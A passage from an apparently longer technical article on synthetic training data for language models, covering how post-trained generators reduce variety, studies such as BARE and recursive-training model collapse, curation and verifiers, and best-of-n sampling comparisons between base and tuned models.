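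Voting lowers accuracy when a model's most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, it lowered Think's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9% and the base model's from 10.0% to 8.6%, so models can repeat popular misconceptions without post-training.

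## Synthetic training data

In a training set, unlike in a vote, near-identical answers are a problem even when they are correct.

### From prompt to student

A developer who wants to improve a small model's school mathematics might write a prompt containing a few seed examples, which are real problems that show what to produce. A larger model, the generator, answers the prompt a thousand times. The developer then filters out broken problems, wrong solutions and near-copies, and fine-tunes the small model, the student, on the rest.

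Synthetic data can lose variety at every step before training. If every prompt contains the same three seed examples, the generator starts from the same material each time. The generator's own loss of diversity then makes its answers more alike. A quality filter can narrow the set further if, like human raters, it favours typical text.

Suppose school mathematics consists of 100 types of problem. In 1,000 attempts, a generator that covered them evenly would write about ten problems of each type and would almost certainly miss none. A narrower generator might spend 90% of its attempts on ten types and spread the rest evenly over the other 90. It would write about 90 problems of each common type and miss about 30 of the rarer types. If the developer kept at most ten problems of each type, only about 200 of the 1,000 would remain. This filter removes surplus problems only after the developer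 has generated them, and it can't supply the missing types. The narrower generator would need 9,000 attempts to average ten problems of each rarer type.

Filters for near-copies often compare wording. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, measured the overlap between generated texts on a scale from 0 to 1 and set the limit at 0.4. They also removed generated texts that nearly copied the human examples in the prompt. A filter like this catches a word problem that differs from another by one sentence, but it may keep two problems about different people that need the same calculation.

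### Drafting with a base model

*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) splits data generation between two models. A base model drafts each item, and a post-trained model then corrects each draft separately. In one example, the base model writes a problem about 45 pupils and buses that hold 23 each, and concludes that the school needs one bus and a van. The post-trained model keeps the idea for the problem but edits the question to rule out a van and corrects the answer to two buses.

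For the main mathematics experiment, each method generated 1,000 problems with solutions from the same three seed examples. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on each set and tested the resulting models on 500 GSM8K problems. In the table, "similarity" is the average similarity between the embeddings of the generated problems, so a lower figure means more variety.

| Training data | Similarity | Student's accuracy |
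|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.8% |
| 1,000 real GSM8K problems | – | 26.6% |
| 70B instruct model | 0.421 | 17.8% |
| 70B base model | 0.313 | 22.4% |
| Instruct drafts, corrected by the instruct model | 0.422 | 25.4% |
| Base drafts, corrected by the instruct model (BARE) | 0.305 | 29.8% |
| Instruct drafts, corrected by GPT-4o | 0.421 | 30.8% |
| Base drafts, corrected by GPT-4o (BARE) | 0.302 | 35.8% |

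(The paper's text once gives 32.8% for the BARE result of 29.8%. The higher figure belongs to a run in which GPT-4o corrected drafts from an 8-billion-parameter base model.)

Training the student on the instruct model's problems made it worse than not training it. Problems generated by direct requests had the same effect in the mathematics test of verbalized sampling. The base model's problems were more varied but less realistic, and training on them hardly changed the student's accuracy. After the problems were corrected, training on them produced a better student than training on real problems.

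The two rows with corrected instruct drafts are controls, because editing might improve drafts from any model. Correction by GPT-4o added about 13 points of accuracy for both kinds of draft, while using a base model to write the drafts added 4 to 5 points. The smaller effect is uncertain because, with 500 test problems, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, although the two comparisons agree. The paper also gives two figures for uncorrected instruct data, 17.8% in the main results and 22.4% beside the controls. If the higher figure is right, uncorrected base data had no advantage over instruct data.

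BARE's results on other tasks depended on model size. The next table compares data from the instruct model alone with BARE data, using Llama 3.1 models of each size.

| Task | 8B instruct | 8B BARE | 70B instruct | 70B BARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions on Wikipedia passages) | 49% | 58% | 55% | 54% |
| PubMedQA (questions on medical abstracts) | 72% | 73% | 73% | 79% |
| LiveCodeBench (predicting test outputs) | 20.6% | 28.1% | 26.0% | 25.6% |
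| Newsgroups (sorting messages by topic) | 26% | 40% | 30% | 49% |
| Enron (detecting spam, F1 score) | 0.753 | 0.872 | 0.848 | 0.771 |

With the smaller models, BARE was ahead on every task. With the larger ones, it was slightly behind on HotpotQA and LiveCodeBench, and clearly behind on spam detection. Zhu and colleagues attribute the two small deficits to the corrector, and replacing it with GPT-4o put BARE ahead on both tasks. The same change lowered the PubMedQA result from 79% to 63%. The HotpotQA and PubMedQA tests had only 100 questions each, so small differences on them mean little.

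On LiveCodeBench, the base model's output was less varied than the instruct model's because it copied phrases from the seed examples. On HotpotQA, the two were about equally varied (similarities of 0.209 and 0.216). Zhu and colleagues consider the HotpotQA figures too noisy for firm conclusions, but the prompts may explain the tie. Each HotpotQA prompt included passages for the questions to draw on, and the passages came from 100 different simulated searches. An instruct model that follows its prompt closely will write different questions about different passages.

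### More seed examples

If varied prompts can make up for a generator's low diversity, BARE's advantage should shrink as the number of seed examples grows. Zhu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with seed sets of 3 to 3,000 problems. Each method still generated 1,000 problems from prompts with three seed examples each, now drawn at random from the seed set.

The student trained on instruct data improved from 17.8% with three seeds to 28.4% with the next seed set size tested. With about 100 seeds, it roughly matched BARE, whose results varied between about 30% and 37% without a clear trend. With 3,000 seeds, both methods gave 33.4%. So a hundred real problems helped the student about as much as writing the drafts with a base model instead of the instruct model.

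The arithmetic of the prompts helps to explain this. With three seeds, every prompt contains the same examples. With 100, there are 161,700 possible sets of three, so nearly every one of the thousand prompts is different. In terms of entropy, if X is the prompt and Y the generated item, then

H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y)

The first term on the right is the average variety among answers to the same prompt, which post-training reduces. The second, the mutual information, is the variety that comes from differences between prompts. With a single prompt, the second term is zero, so the set loses as much variety as the model has lost. But a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt could still produce 10,000 different items from 10,000 different documents, one from each, as long as it doesn't write the same thing for different documents.

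That last condition can fail. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write mathematics problems, varying the examples between prompts didn't make the problems more varied: their similarity was 0.463, compared with 0.427 when the examples were fixed. The student's improvement in the seed test may therefore come partly from a more representative range of real problems, and not only from greater variety.

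Wang and colleagues, who developed the separate scores for fidelity and diversity, tested the link between varied data and student accuracy more directly. They built seven synthetic versions of GSM8K, all about the same size, by having GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite between 0.1% and 10% of the original problems (roughly 7 to 750 problems). They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama base model on each version. The students' accuracy had a correlation of 0.973 with the diversity scores and no significant correlation with the fidelity scores.

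The correlation rests on only seven data points, and anything else that improves with the number of seeds would also produce it. Still, the same post-trained model wrote the problems in every version, so differences between generators can't explain the result. A version with one rewrite of every GSM8K problem even produced a better student than the original problems did. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of good synthetic data, but the solutions came from a GPT-5 model and may just be clearer than the human ones.

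Large pipelines usually start with far more than 100 seeds. Zhu and colleagues cite one method for generating programming exercises that uses 80,000 code snippets and another that uses more than 500,000 passages of text. Switching to a base model probably adds little variety to such pipelines. It helps most where real examples are scarce, as in specialized clinical research.

Zhu and colleagues leave open how far the figure of 100 seeds generalizes. It was also 10% of the generated set. If the number needed stays at 10% of the dataset, a million items would need 100,000 seeds. If it depends on how broad the subject is, 100 might always be enough for school mathematics and far too few for medicine.

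### Rewriting real documents

The safest way to keep variety is to base each generated item on a different real document and change that document as little as possible. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to clean data that developers couldn't otherwise train on, such as text with private information. Each rewrite should pass a test, such as containing no private details, and stay as close to the original as possible. In a trial on more than 20,000 sentences, the model removed 99% of the private details, compared with 53% for a commercial detection service, and mistakenly altered fewer harmless numbers.

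Jiang and colleagues report that the rewritten data matches the diversity of web-scale datasets. The method nearly guarantees this because it keeps most of each document. It makes unusable documents usable but doesn't increase the total number of documents. Rewriting can also take up to about a third as much computing power as a full training run on the same data, although using smaller models can reduce this.

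More ambitious rewriting changes a document's form completely. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used post-trained models to turn web pages into tutorials, lists of questions and answers, tables with a question, or mathematics problems. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter student models from scratch, usually on an equal mix of rewritten and original text, and averaged their scores over 12 benchmarks. All four formats beat DCLM, the best ordinary web dataset they tried, which scored 13.8 out of 100.

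Here a generator produced repetitive outputs even though every prompt contained a different document. The researchers compared 1,000 mathematics problems each from SmolLM2 and Qwen 3, two models with 1.7 billion parameters. All of Qwen 3's outputs had a complete problem and solution, compared with only 68% of SmolLM2's. But 115 of Qwen 3's outputs began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. In a larger sample of 10,000, more than three-quarters of Qwen 3's outputs started with the label "Problem:". Yet models trained on SmolLM2's data performed better, averaging 16.6 across the four formats against 14.5 for those trained on Qwen 3's.

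Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to "template collapse", in which a generator follows a format so consistently that the student soon has little left to learn from it. This is possible, but they also credit SmolLM2's lead to its training, which included explicit rewriting tasks, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations. A repeated label is also a superficial kind of sameness, because two texts that begin with "Problem:" can describe quite different problems. Across all their generators, rigid formatting correlated only weakly with lower student scores (−0.29).

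Training on synthetic text alone gave worse results than mixing it with real web text. Adding real text raised scores by about 1 to 2 points for three of the formats, but by only 0.1 for mathematics problems. The gains were mainly on tests of everyday reasoning, and Niklaus and colleagues attribute them to the wider range of language on the web. This isn't evidence about post-training, because a dataset made up entirely of tutorials has less range than the web whoever writes them, and the study had no base model among its generators.

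Rewriting can also extend the supply of useful documents. Student models trained only on high-quality web text scored 11.8. Replacing half of that text with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score to 13.0, so low-quality pages contain material that the high-quality text lacks, or at least material that a model can present more usefully.

### Attributes, personas and several generators

Developers without a suitable collection of documents can vary the prompts by combining different attributes. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool of the same name from the chip company NVIDIA, which draws these attributes at random before any model generates text. For a dataset of database queries, the tool picked an industry, a topic, a difficulty level, a style of request and a type of flaw in the data, then passed these choices to the generator.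 Twenty industries, ten topics, three difficulty levels and five request styles are enough for 3,000 different prompts.

This approach has a practical advantage over asking a model to be diverse, because the developer can check the finished set against the intended mix. The check matters because filtering can change that mix. In the database project, quality checks rejected about 68% of 300,000 candidates. If difficult queries fail more often than easy ones, the remaining set will be easier than planned. The 96,500 queries that passed helped raise accuracy on a standard benchmark from 26.8% to 41.8%. However, Greco and colleagues don't compare them with a uniform dataset of the same size and quality, so we can't tell how much the random attributes contributed to the gain.

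Personas, short descriptions of imaginary people for the model to write as, are a popular kind of attribute. Zhu and colleagues found that they made GPT-4o's mathematics problems as varied as a base model's (a similarity of 0.308 against 0.313). But the student model trained on these problems reached only 24%, compared with 22% for ordinary GPT-4o prompts and 33% when GPT-4o corrected drafts from an 8-billion-parameter base model. The personas mostly changed the story around a problem, not the mathematics. A problem about a nurse and one about a farmer can have different embeddings but require the same sum, so a student gains little from the variety.

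Another option is to generate the data with several models. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, collected answers to about 15,000 human-written prompts, either from one Llama model or from four models of different families. They fine-tuned Llama students on each set and measured the perplexity of the students' answers, which is low when text is easy for a model to predict. For the 8-billion-parameter student, perplexity was 1.26 after training on one model's answers, 1.38 after training on four models' answers, and 2.68 after training on human-written answers. By this measure, using four models closed less than a tenth of the gap between single-source and human data.

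Even this gain may not reflect more variety. Schaffelder and Gatt measured perplexity with the original Llama model, and the single source was always a Llama model too. So text in the style of other model families would be harder for Llama to predict even if it were just as repetitive. More convincingly, students trained on four sources also became better at predicting human text than those trained on one. But Schaffelder and Gatt did not test whether the students became better at any task.

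*The Synthetic Data Playbook*, Hugging Face's online account of its study of rewritten web pages, reports a more direct test. The team mixed data from several prompts, from several families of generator, or from both. No mixture was significantly better than the best single combination of prompt and generator, and the results were roughly the average of the mixture's parts. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) found that rewriting brought similar gains with different families of generator, which also suggests that extra families add little.

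This is in tension with the conclusion of Niklaus and colleagues that diversity matters more than consistent formatting. The two findings could both hold if the web pages already provided most of the variety, so that a second prompt or generator added little. Hugging Face suggests that mixing might help in training runs longer than the 20 billion tokens it used. The evidence that using several generators improves a student's accuracy is still weak, and a developer with one clearly better generator may reduce that accuracy by mixing in output from others.

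### When uniform data is better

Varied training data can lower the quality of a student model's writing. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, trained a student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write a sentence that uses a few given words, such as "bicycle", "ride" and "street". A larger Qwen model wrote most of the training sets, using three kinds of prompt. In the table, quality reflects how often GPT-4o judged the student's sentences at least as good as human ones and whether they contained all the required words. Variety is the average difference in meaning between the student's own sentences. Both scores are out of 100.

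| Training data | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 35.1 |
| Human-written sentences | 27.2 | 30.7 |
| PersonaHub (data written with personas) | 19.6 | 35.6 |
| Qwen, one sentence per request | 48.3 | 24.6 |
| Qwen, reasoning before each sentence | 41.2 | 32.0 |
| Qwen, four sentences per request | 40.4 | 36.3 |
| Selection from all three Qwen sets | 44.7 | 34.2 |

The student that learned from single-sentence requests wrote the best but least varied sentences. That training set is the right one for an application that needs one good sentence at a time. The result doesn't prove that uniformity raised quality, because a model may write better sentences when it produces one at a time than when it has to produce four. Persona data gave almost the opposite result, with high variety and poor quality.

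The last row shows a compromise. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala discarded implausible sentences, kept those that differed most from others for the same words, and then ranked the rest by quality and variety together. The student trained on this data wrote sentences nearly as varied as the untrained student's and of far higher quality. Gemma 3 27B's sentences were much more alike to begin with, and training on the selected data doubled their variety from 14.7 to 30.7 and nearly doubled their quality. Data from a post-trained generator can therefore make another post-trained model's output more varied if the developer selects the data for variety.

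A consistent format can help without making the content uniform. If 1,000 training examples are split across ten layouts, each layout appears only about a hundred times, and some of the student model's training goes towards learning the layouts. In its correction step, BARE prompts the post-trained model to make each problem more like the seed examples in style without changing its theme, which deliberately reduces variety in form while keeping variety in content. In another NVIDIA project that Greco and colleagues describe, nearly 10,000 training examples were all in JSON but varied in topic and structure. Accuracy rose from 80.2% to 86.9% on a JSON benchmark and from 64.5% to 72.1% on a test that included other formats.

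This has limits, because a student model trained on only one phrasing of a request may do worse when users phrase it differently. NVIDIA's developers varied the wording, tone and position of instructions without changing the underlying tasks, and this roughly halved how much a model's results depended on the wording of the prompt. It is harder to judge whether worked solutions should all follow a single style of reasoning, because none of these experiments kept the problems the same and changed only the style of the solutions. The case for a single style therefore rests on analogy with results like the JSON one.

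## Training repeatedly on model output

These experiments did not use the student models' output to train further models. If a student writes the training data for another model, and that model writes the data for a third, whatever one model leaves out is missing for all the later ones. The resulting decline that can occur is called model collapse, and the question in this debate is whether a post-trained generator speeds it up.

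### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model has learned this proportion exactly. If the model writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, a new model trained only on those documents can't learn about the disease, and neither can any later model trained only on the new model's output.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They proved that if each model trains on the previous model's output and perfectly reproduces the proportions in its training data, chance alone eventually leaves only one kind of document. The probability that a given kind is the one left equals its original share, so documents about a disease that start as 0.1% of the data eventually disappear with a probability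 of 99.9%. They also proved that if each round fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous round's curve, the variance shrinks to zero.

Those theorems describe an unlimited number of rounds, and the loss can be slow. If each round uses M documents, the chance that two outputs are of different kinds is multiplied by 1 − 1/M on average each round, because two outputs of the new model trace back to the same training document with probability 1/M. With M = 1,000, that chance takes about 690 rounds to halve, although the rarest kinds disappear much sooner. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) also concludes that collapse could be very slow with large samples and nearly optimal training.

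Real training is not optimal, and Shumailov and colleagues describe two further sources of error. A model may be too simple to represent its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, and the training procedure may be biased. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters and concludes that biased estimates speed up collapse.

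Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then trained the next model on its continuations of passages from that text, and repeated the process. Prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models' perplexity on real text worsened by 20 to 28 points when the rounds after the first used no real data, but only slightly when each round included a random 10% of the original data.

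However, these models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling one. The experiment therefore combined the accidental loss of rare text with strong sharpening, and its results can't be used to determine how much each contributed.

### Keeping the original data

In Shumailov and colleagues' harsher setting, each model's output replaces the data that came before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, consider it more realistic that new data accumulates alongside the old. They compared the two cases mathematically for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. With replacement, the nth model's squared error is n times the first model's. With accumulation, it is

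1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By the tenth model, the error has grown tenfold with replacement but only to 1.55 times its original size with accumulation. Every batch of generated data adds noise, but the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the training set, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/n².

A larger dataset alone doesn't have this effect. If the nth model trains on n batches, all generated by the model before it, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows slowly but without limit.

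Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The error on test stories rose from one model to the next with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. This is good evidence that keeping the original data prevents further decline. However, the "real" data was itself the output of post-trained models, so the result doesn't show how well a series of models would preserve the variety of human writing.

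Rare details can also disappear even when the average error stays limited. In the same paper's experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error, but the models seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. Researchers disagree about whether accumulation "avoids collapse" partly because they use "collapse" to mean both growing error and the loss of variety.

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) adds conditions to the reassuring result. It studies a developer who pools all data equally and can't tell which of it is synthetic. When the task is to estimate an average, the squared error after t rounds shrinks roughly as 1/t if at most half of each round's new data is synthetic. If the synthetic share s is higher, the squared error shrinks as 1/t^(2(1 − s)). At 90% synthetic, halving the squared error takes 32 times as many rounds,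 instead of twice as many.

If all the new data is synthetic, the error settles at the same 1.64 times its original size. Accumulation limits the error in this case, but the developer would have done better to use only the first batch of real data. Amin and colleagues also proved that standard training can stop improving on a simple classification task once more than half of the new data is synthetic. Other algorithms still learn the correct rule, although the proof does not account for how much computing power they would need.

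Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) proved in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* that collapse can spread between models. In linear regression and a broader class of statistical models, a model that trains on real data will still collapse if it also trains on the output of a model that learns only from itself.

Training on all the accumulated data also takes more compute as the dataset grows. A developer could instead train each model on a fixed-size sample of everything collected so far, but *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites earlier work in which this led to a slow decline.

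### Retraining on the answers people prefer

None of these theorems involves human preferences, but people often choose which outputs to publish. For example, the image generator Midjourney gives users four pictures per request and lets them enlarge a favourite, and a public dataset collects the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each new model trains on such choices.

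In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds,

p_t(y) ∝ p_0(y) · exp(t · r(y))

This is the RLHF optimum from earlier with a KL penalty of strength b = 1/t, so more rounds of selection have the same effect as a weaker penalty. This can happen without anyone training a reward model or running reinforcement learning.

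Ferbach and colleagues proved that the expected reward rises towards the highest available level and the reward's variance falls to zero, as answers below that level eventually disappear. As in RLHF, however, answers that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other, so the model can still give different answers even when the reward no longer varies.

If each round also includes real data, the expected reward still ends up higher than at the start, but the model stays within a fixed distance of the real distribution. The proof requires real data to make up more than half of each round's data when users choose between two outputs, and more than three-quarters when they choose among four.

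The paper's experiments used models of simple two-dimensional data and small photographs, not language models. In one experiment, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its label for the object in a photograph. This reward wasn't designed to favour any type of object, but over ten rounds some types became much more common than others. When two-thirds of the data was real, the proportions stayed roughly equal.

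### Two equally good answers

Suppose a model gives two equally good answers, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. Selecting by reward leaves this split unchanged if both answers earn the same reward. However, a post-trained generator may favour the more common answer simply because it is common. If the typicality bias described earlier is strong enough (g = 2), each round squares the odds between the two answers, which has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.5.

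The odds start at 1.5 to 1, then become 2.25 to 1, about 5 to 1, and so on. The table shows the share of the more common answer in three situations. In the last column, each round adds as much generated data as there was real data at the start.

| Round | Only the latest output | Half real data in every round | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 84% | 68% | 69% |
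| 3 | 96% | 71% | 72% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 75% | 86% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 75% | 98% |

Without real data, the less common answer almost disappears in four rounds. When half of each round's data is real, the common answer settles at 75%, because sharpening raises 75% to 90% and averaging this with the real 60% gives 75% again. The less common answer survives at 25%, below its real share of 40%. With 10% real data per round, it would settle at about 4%.

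Keeping all the data delays the loss of diversity but doesn't prevent it, because the original data makes up an ever smaller share of the total. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' bound doesn't cover sharpening, because their proof assumes that generated data adds random noise, which tends to cancel out, while sharpening shifts the output in the same direction every time.

The example assumes perfect training, unlimited samples and the same amount of sharpening in each round. Real tuning could sharpen the odds far less or far more.

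### What happens with a sharpened generator

*Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of drift in experiments that kept all earlier data. The first experiment simulated a Markov chain, a process that picks each symbol at random, with probabilities that depend on the previous symbol. Each round added 5,000 symbols, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, to an original set of 20,000. Over 5,000 rounds, the process drifted towards fixed, repeating sequences.

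They then trained a small language model on three novels. Its error grew about 90 times as fast at a temperature of 0.7 as at 1.0, where accumulation was almost harmless. A further test with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, used only a temperature of 0.8, so it can't show how much temperature mattered.

The proposed remedy adds a training term based on the model's own samples at a high temperature, which keeps every option's probability from falling close to zero. It stopped the drift in the two smaller systems. In GPT-2 it only slowed the decline, and perplexity reached about 980 after 15 rounds, compared with 1,960 without the remedy.

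These results are in tension with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments at a temperature of 0.3. The lower temperature sped up the decline when new data replaced the old, but adding new data to the old still prevented it. These accumulation runs may have been too short to show a slow drift, since the paper's sample stories from those runs stop at the fifth model.

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) compared several sampling methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2 on Wikipedia text, then trained nine more generations, each on continuations the previous one wrote. The table shows the change from the first generation to the last. The diversity score falls when a text repeats its own phrases, and human text scores 89.

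| Sampling method | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 diversity | SmolLM2 perplexity | SmolLM2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 29 → 59 | 95 → 100 | 13 → 15 | 91 → 92 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 29 → 45 | 88 → 25 | 13 → 24 | 83 → 24 |
| Top-k (k = 50) | 29 → 48 | 85 → 70 | 13 → 19 | 83 → 57 |
| Most likely token only | 29 → 83 | 1 → 1 | 13 → 90 | 7 → 3 |

Even the slight sharpening at a temperature of 0.9 cut diversity by about 70% in both models. Different texts also became more alike on a separate measure. SmolLM2's diversity hardly fell at a temperature of 1, so the sharpening caused most of its loss at 0.9.

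The GPT-2 results are harder to reconcile with the view that lost diversity undermines synthetic data. At a temperature of 1, the model's text stayed varied, but by the last generation it barely resembled human writing, and its perplexity was worse than at 0.9. Lowering the temperature removed some of the model's mistakes but also most of its variety. A post-trained generator might have the same effect, accumulating errors more slowly but losing variety faster.

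No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. In such a test, a base model and its post-trained version would each generate training data for a separate series of successors, with the same prompts and the same amount of real data. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety after one course of post-training, which indicates how narrow the first generator's output would be but not what would happen to later models. Lowering a base model's temperature is an imperfect substitute for post-training, which also changes which answers a model favours and how well it follows varied prompts.

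On the available evidence, a post-trained generator probably speeds up the loss of variety when its output replaces most of the real data and the prompts add little variety. The size of this effect is unknown. Developers who can't tell which of their data is real have at least a partial defence. Drayson and colleagues trained a detector to recognize machine-written text, then used its scores to favour text that was probably written by humans during training. This prevented collapse in their tests, and it improved performance when the data contained enough human text.

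### Filters, competing preferences and verifiers

Filtering generated data can either slow the loss of diversity or cause it. For example, a hospital that treats few children might generate synthetic patient records and keep those most similar to its real ones. It would then discard accurate records of childhood illnesses.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, proved for normally distributed data that such a filter drives variance towards zero, even if the original data stays in the pool. In their simulations with accumulation, variance fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The proof assumes that the filter ranks samples by their closeness to a single ideal point, so the generated samples can be expected to converge there. The more important result is that accumulation doesn't prevent this. As a remedy, they propose a common reference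 that several institutions can build without sharing their raw data.

Differences in users' preferences can preserve more than one kind of answer. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, extended the selection model of Ferbach and colleagues to two groups of users with different preferences. Suppose the first group makes 60% of the choices and the second 40%. If each group's favourite answers don't appeal to the other group at all, the model settles at a 60–40 split between the two sets of favourites. If each group's preference boosts the other group's favourites by up to a tenth as much as its own, the first group's favourites end up as between 56% and 67% of the model's answers.

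This theorem requires answers favoured by each group to be present at the start and all other answers to become less common in every round. The only simulation accompanying the main argument uses two clusters of points. Answers that neither group favours still disappear, and the final split reflects who makes the choices rather than how common each answer was in the original data. If both groups prefer familiar text, adding the second group won't protect unusual answers.

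Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) proved in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that when models train on each other's output, using more human-selected data for one model can make that model less aligned with its users' preferences in the long run. The added selection also changes the second model, whose output then feeds back into the first. With enough real data in every round, both models settle at a stable point, but that point may still be worse for users than the one they would have reached with less selection.

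Developers who monitor only broad categories may miss losses within them. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators repeatedly on pictures of clothing and accessories, adding random changes to some of the generated data. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share and ambiguous pictures had replaced them.

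A verifier can improve the model, not just slow its decline, because it adds information the generator lacks. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, but a model's answers centre on 12. If they are spread evenly from 6 to 18 and the verifier accepts anything within 1 of the truth, the accepted answers average 10, and training on them corrects the model. If the answers range only from 10.5 to 13.5, the accepted ones average 10.75, so training corrects the model only partly. If they range from 11.5 to 12.5, the verifier rejects them all, and there is nothing to train on.

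*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) proves a version of this for linear regression with a verifier that never misjudges an answer. If the verifier is strict enough relative to the random spread of the generated answers, the original error shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round, without any new real data. But a stricter verifier also leaves fewer examples to train on, which can eventually increase the error when training updates only some of the model's parameters.

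Some variety among generated answers is therefore useful even to someone who wants only the correct one. If a generator keeps repeating the same mistake, even a perfect verifier has no correct answer to select. A verifier will accept a rare correct solution, but it can't restore one that the generator no longer produces.

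## Best-of-n sampling and majority voting

Best-of-n sampling also depends on which answers the model still gives after post-training. Post-training usually improves the average answer, so a weaker but more varied model can produce a better best answer only if the user draws enough samples.

### How a better model can lose

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per sample of solving each problem in a set. A tuned model has a 90% chance per sample on half of the problems and never solves the rest. With a perfect verifier, the expected share of problems solved within n samples is 1 − 0.95^n for the base model and 0.5 × (1 − 0.1^n) for the tuned one. The tuned model nearly reaches its 50% ceiling within two samples, and the base model passes it at the 14th.

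Something similar happens when quality is a matter of degree. Suppose the base model's answers have scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1, while the tuned model's have a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.3. The expected score of the best of n answers is

mean + spread × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected largest of n draws from a standard bell curve. The base model overtakes when m(n) exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Since m(8) is 1.42 and m(9) is 1.49, it overtakes at the ninth sample.

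| Samples | Problems solved, base | Problems solved, tuned | Best score, base | Best score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 34% | 50% | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 9 | 37% | 50% | 1.49 | 1.45 |
| 13 | 49% | 50% | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 14 | 51% | 50% | 1.70 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% | 2.51 | 1.75 |

Small changes to these invented numbers change the results a lot. If the tuned model had even a 1% chance per sample of solving each problem in the harder half, it would solve 82% of the set instead of 50% within 100 samples. If the tuned model's average score were 2 instead of 1, the base model would need more than 250 samples to catch up.

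### What a scorer's mistakes cost

Both examples assume a scorer that never errs. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every correct answer but also a share f of the wrong ones, and the user keeps the first answer it accepts. If the model is right with probability p, the accepted answer is correct with probability

p / (p + f(1 − p))

Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept one, but it can't raise this figure. The table gives the resulting ceilings for the two models in the first example.

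| Wrong answers the verifier accepts | Base model's ceiling | Tuned model's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 84% | 49.9% |
| 5% | 51% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 34% | 49.5% |

If the verifier wrongly accepts one in twenty bad answers, the base model loses nearly all of its advantage over the tuned model, because 95% of the base model's answers are wrong. These verifier errors hardly affect the tuned model's results.

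Random errors in a graded score have a milder effect. If the scorer adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the base model's spread, the crossover moves from the ninth sample to the twelfth. With a standard deviation of 2, the crossover takes more than 90 samples. A consistent preference for typical text, like the one raters seem to have, could do more damage.

### Base models that overtake

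Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossovers of this kind in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions trained with RLVR without any SFT first. The models included Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. The researchers drew up to 1,024 samples per problem on six benchmarks, which ranged from school problems (GSM8K) to AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students.

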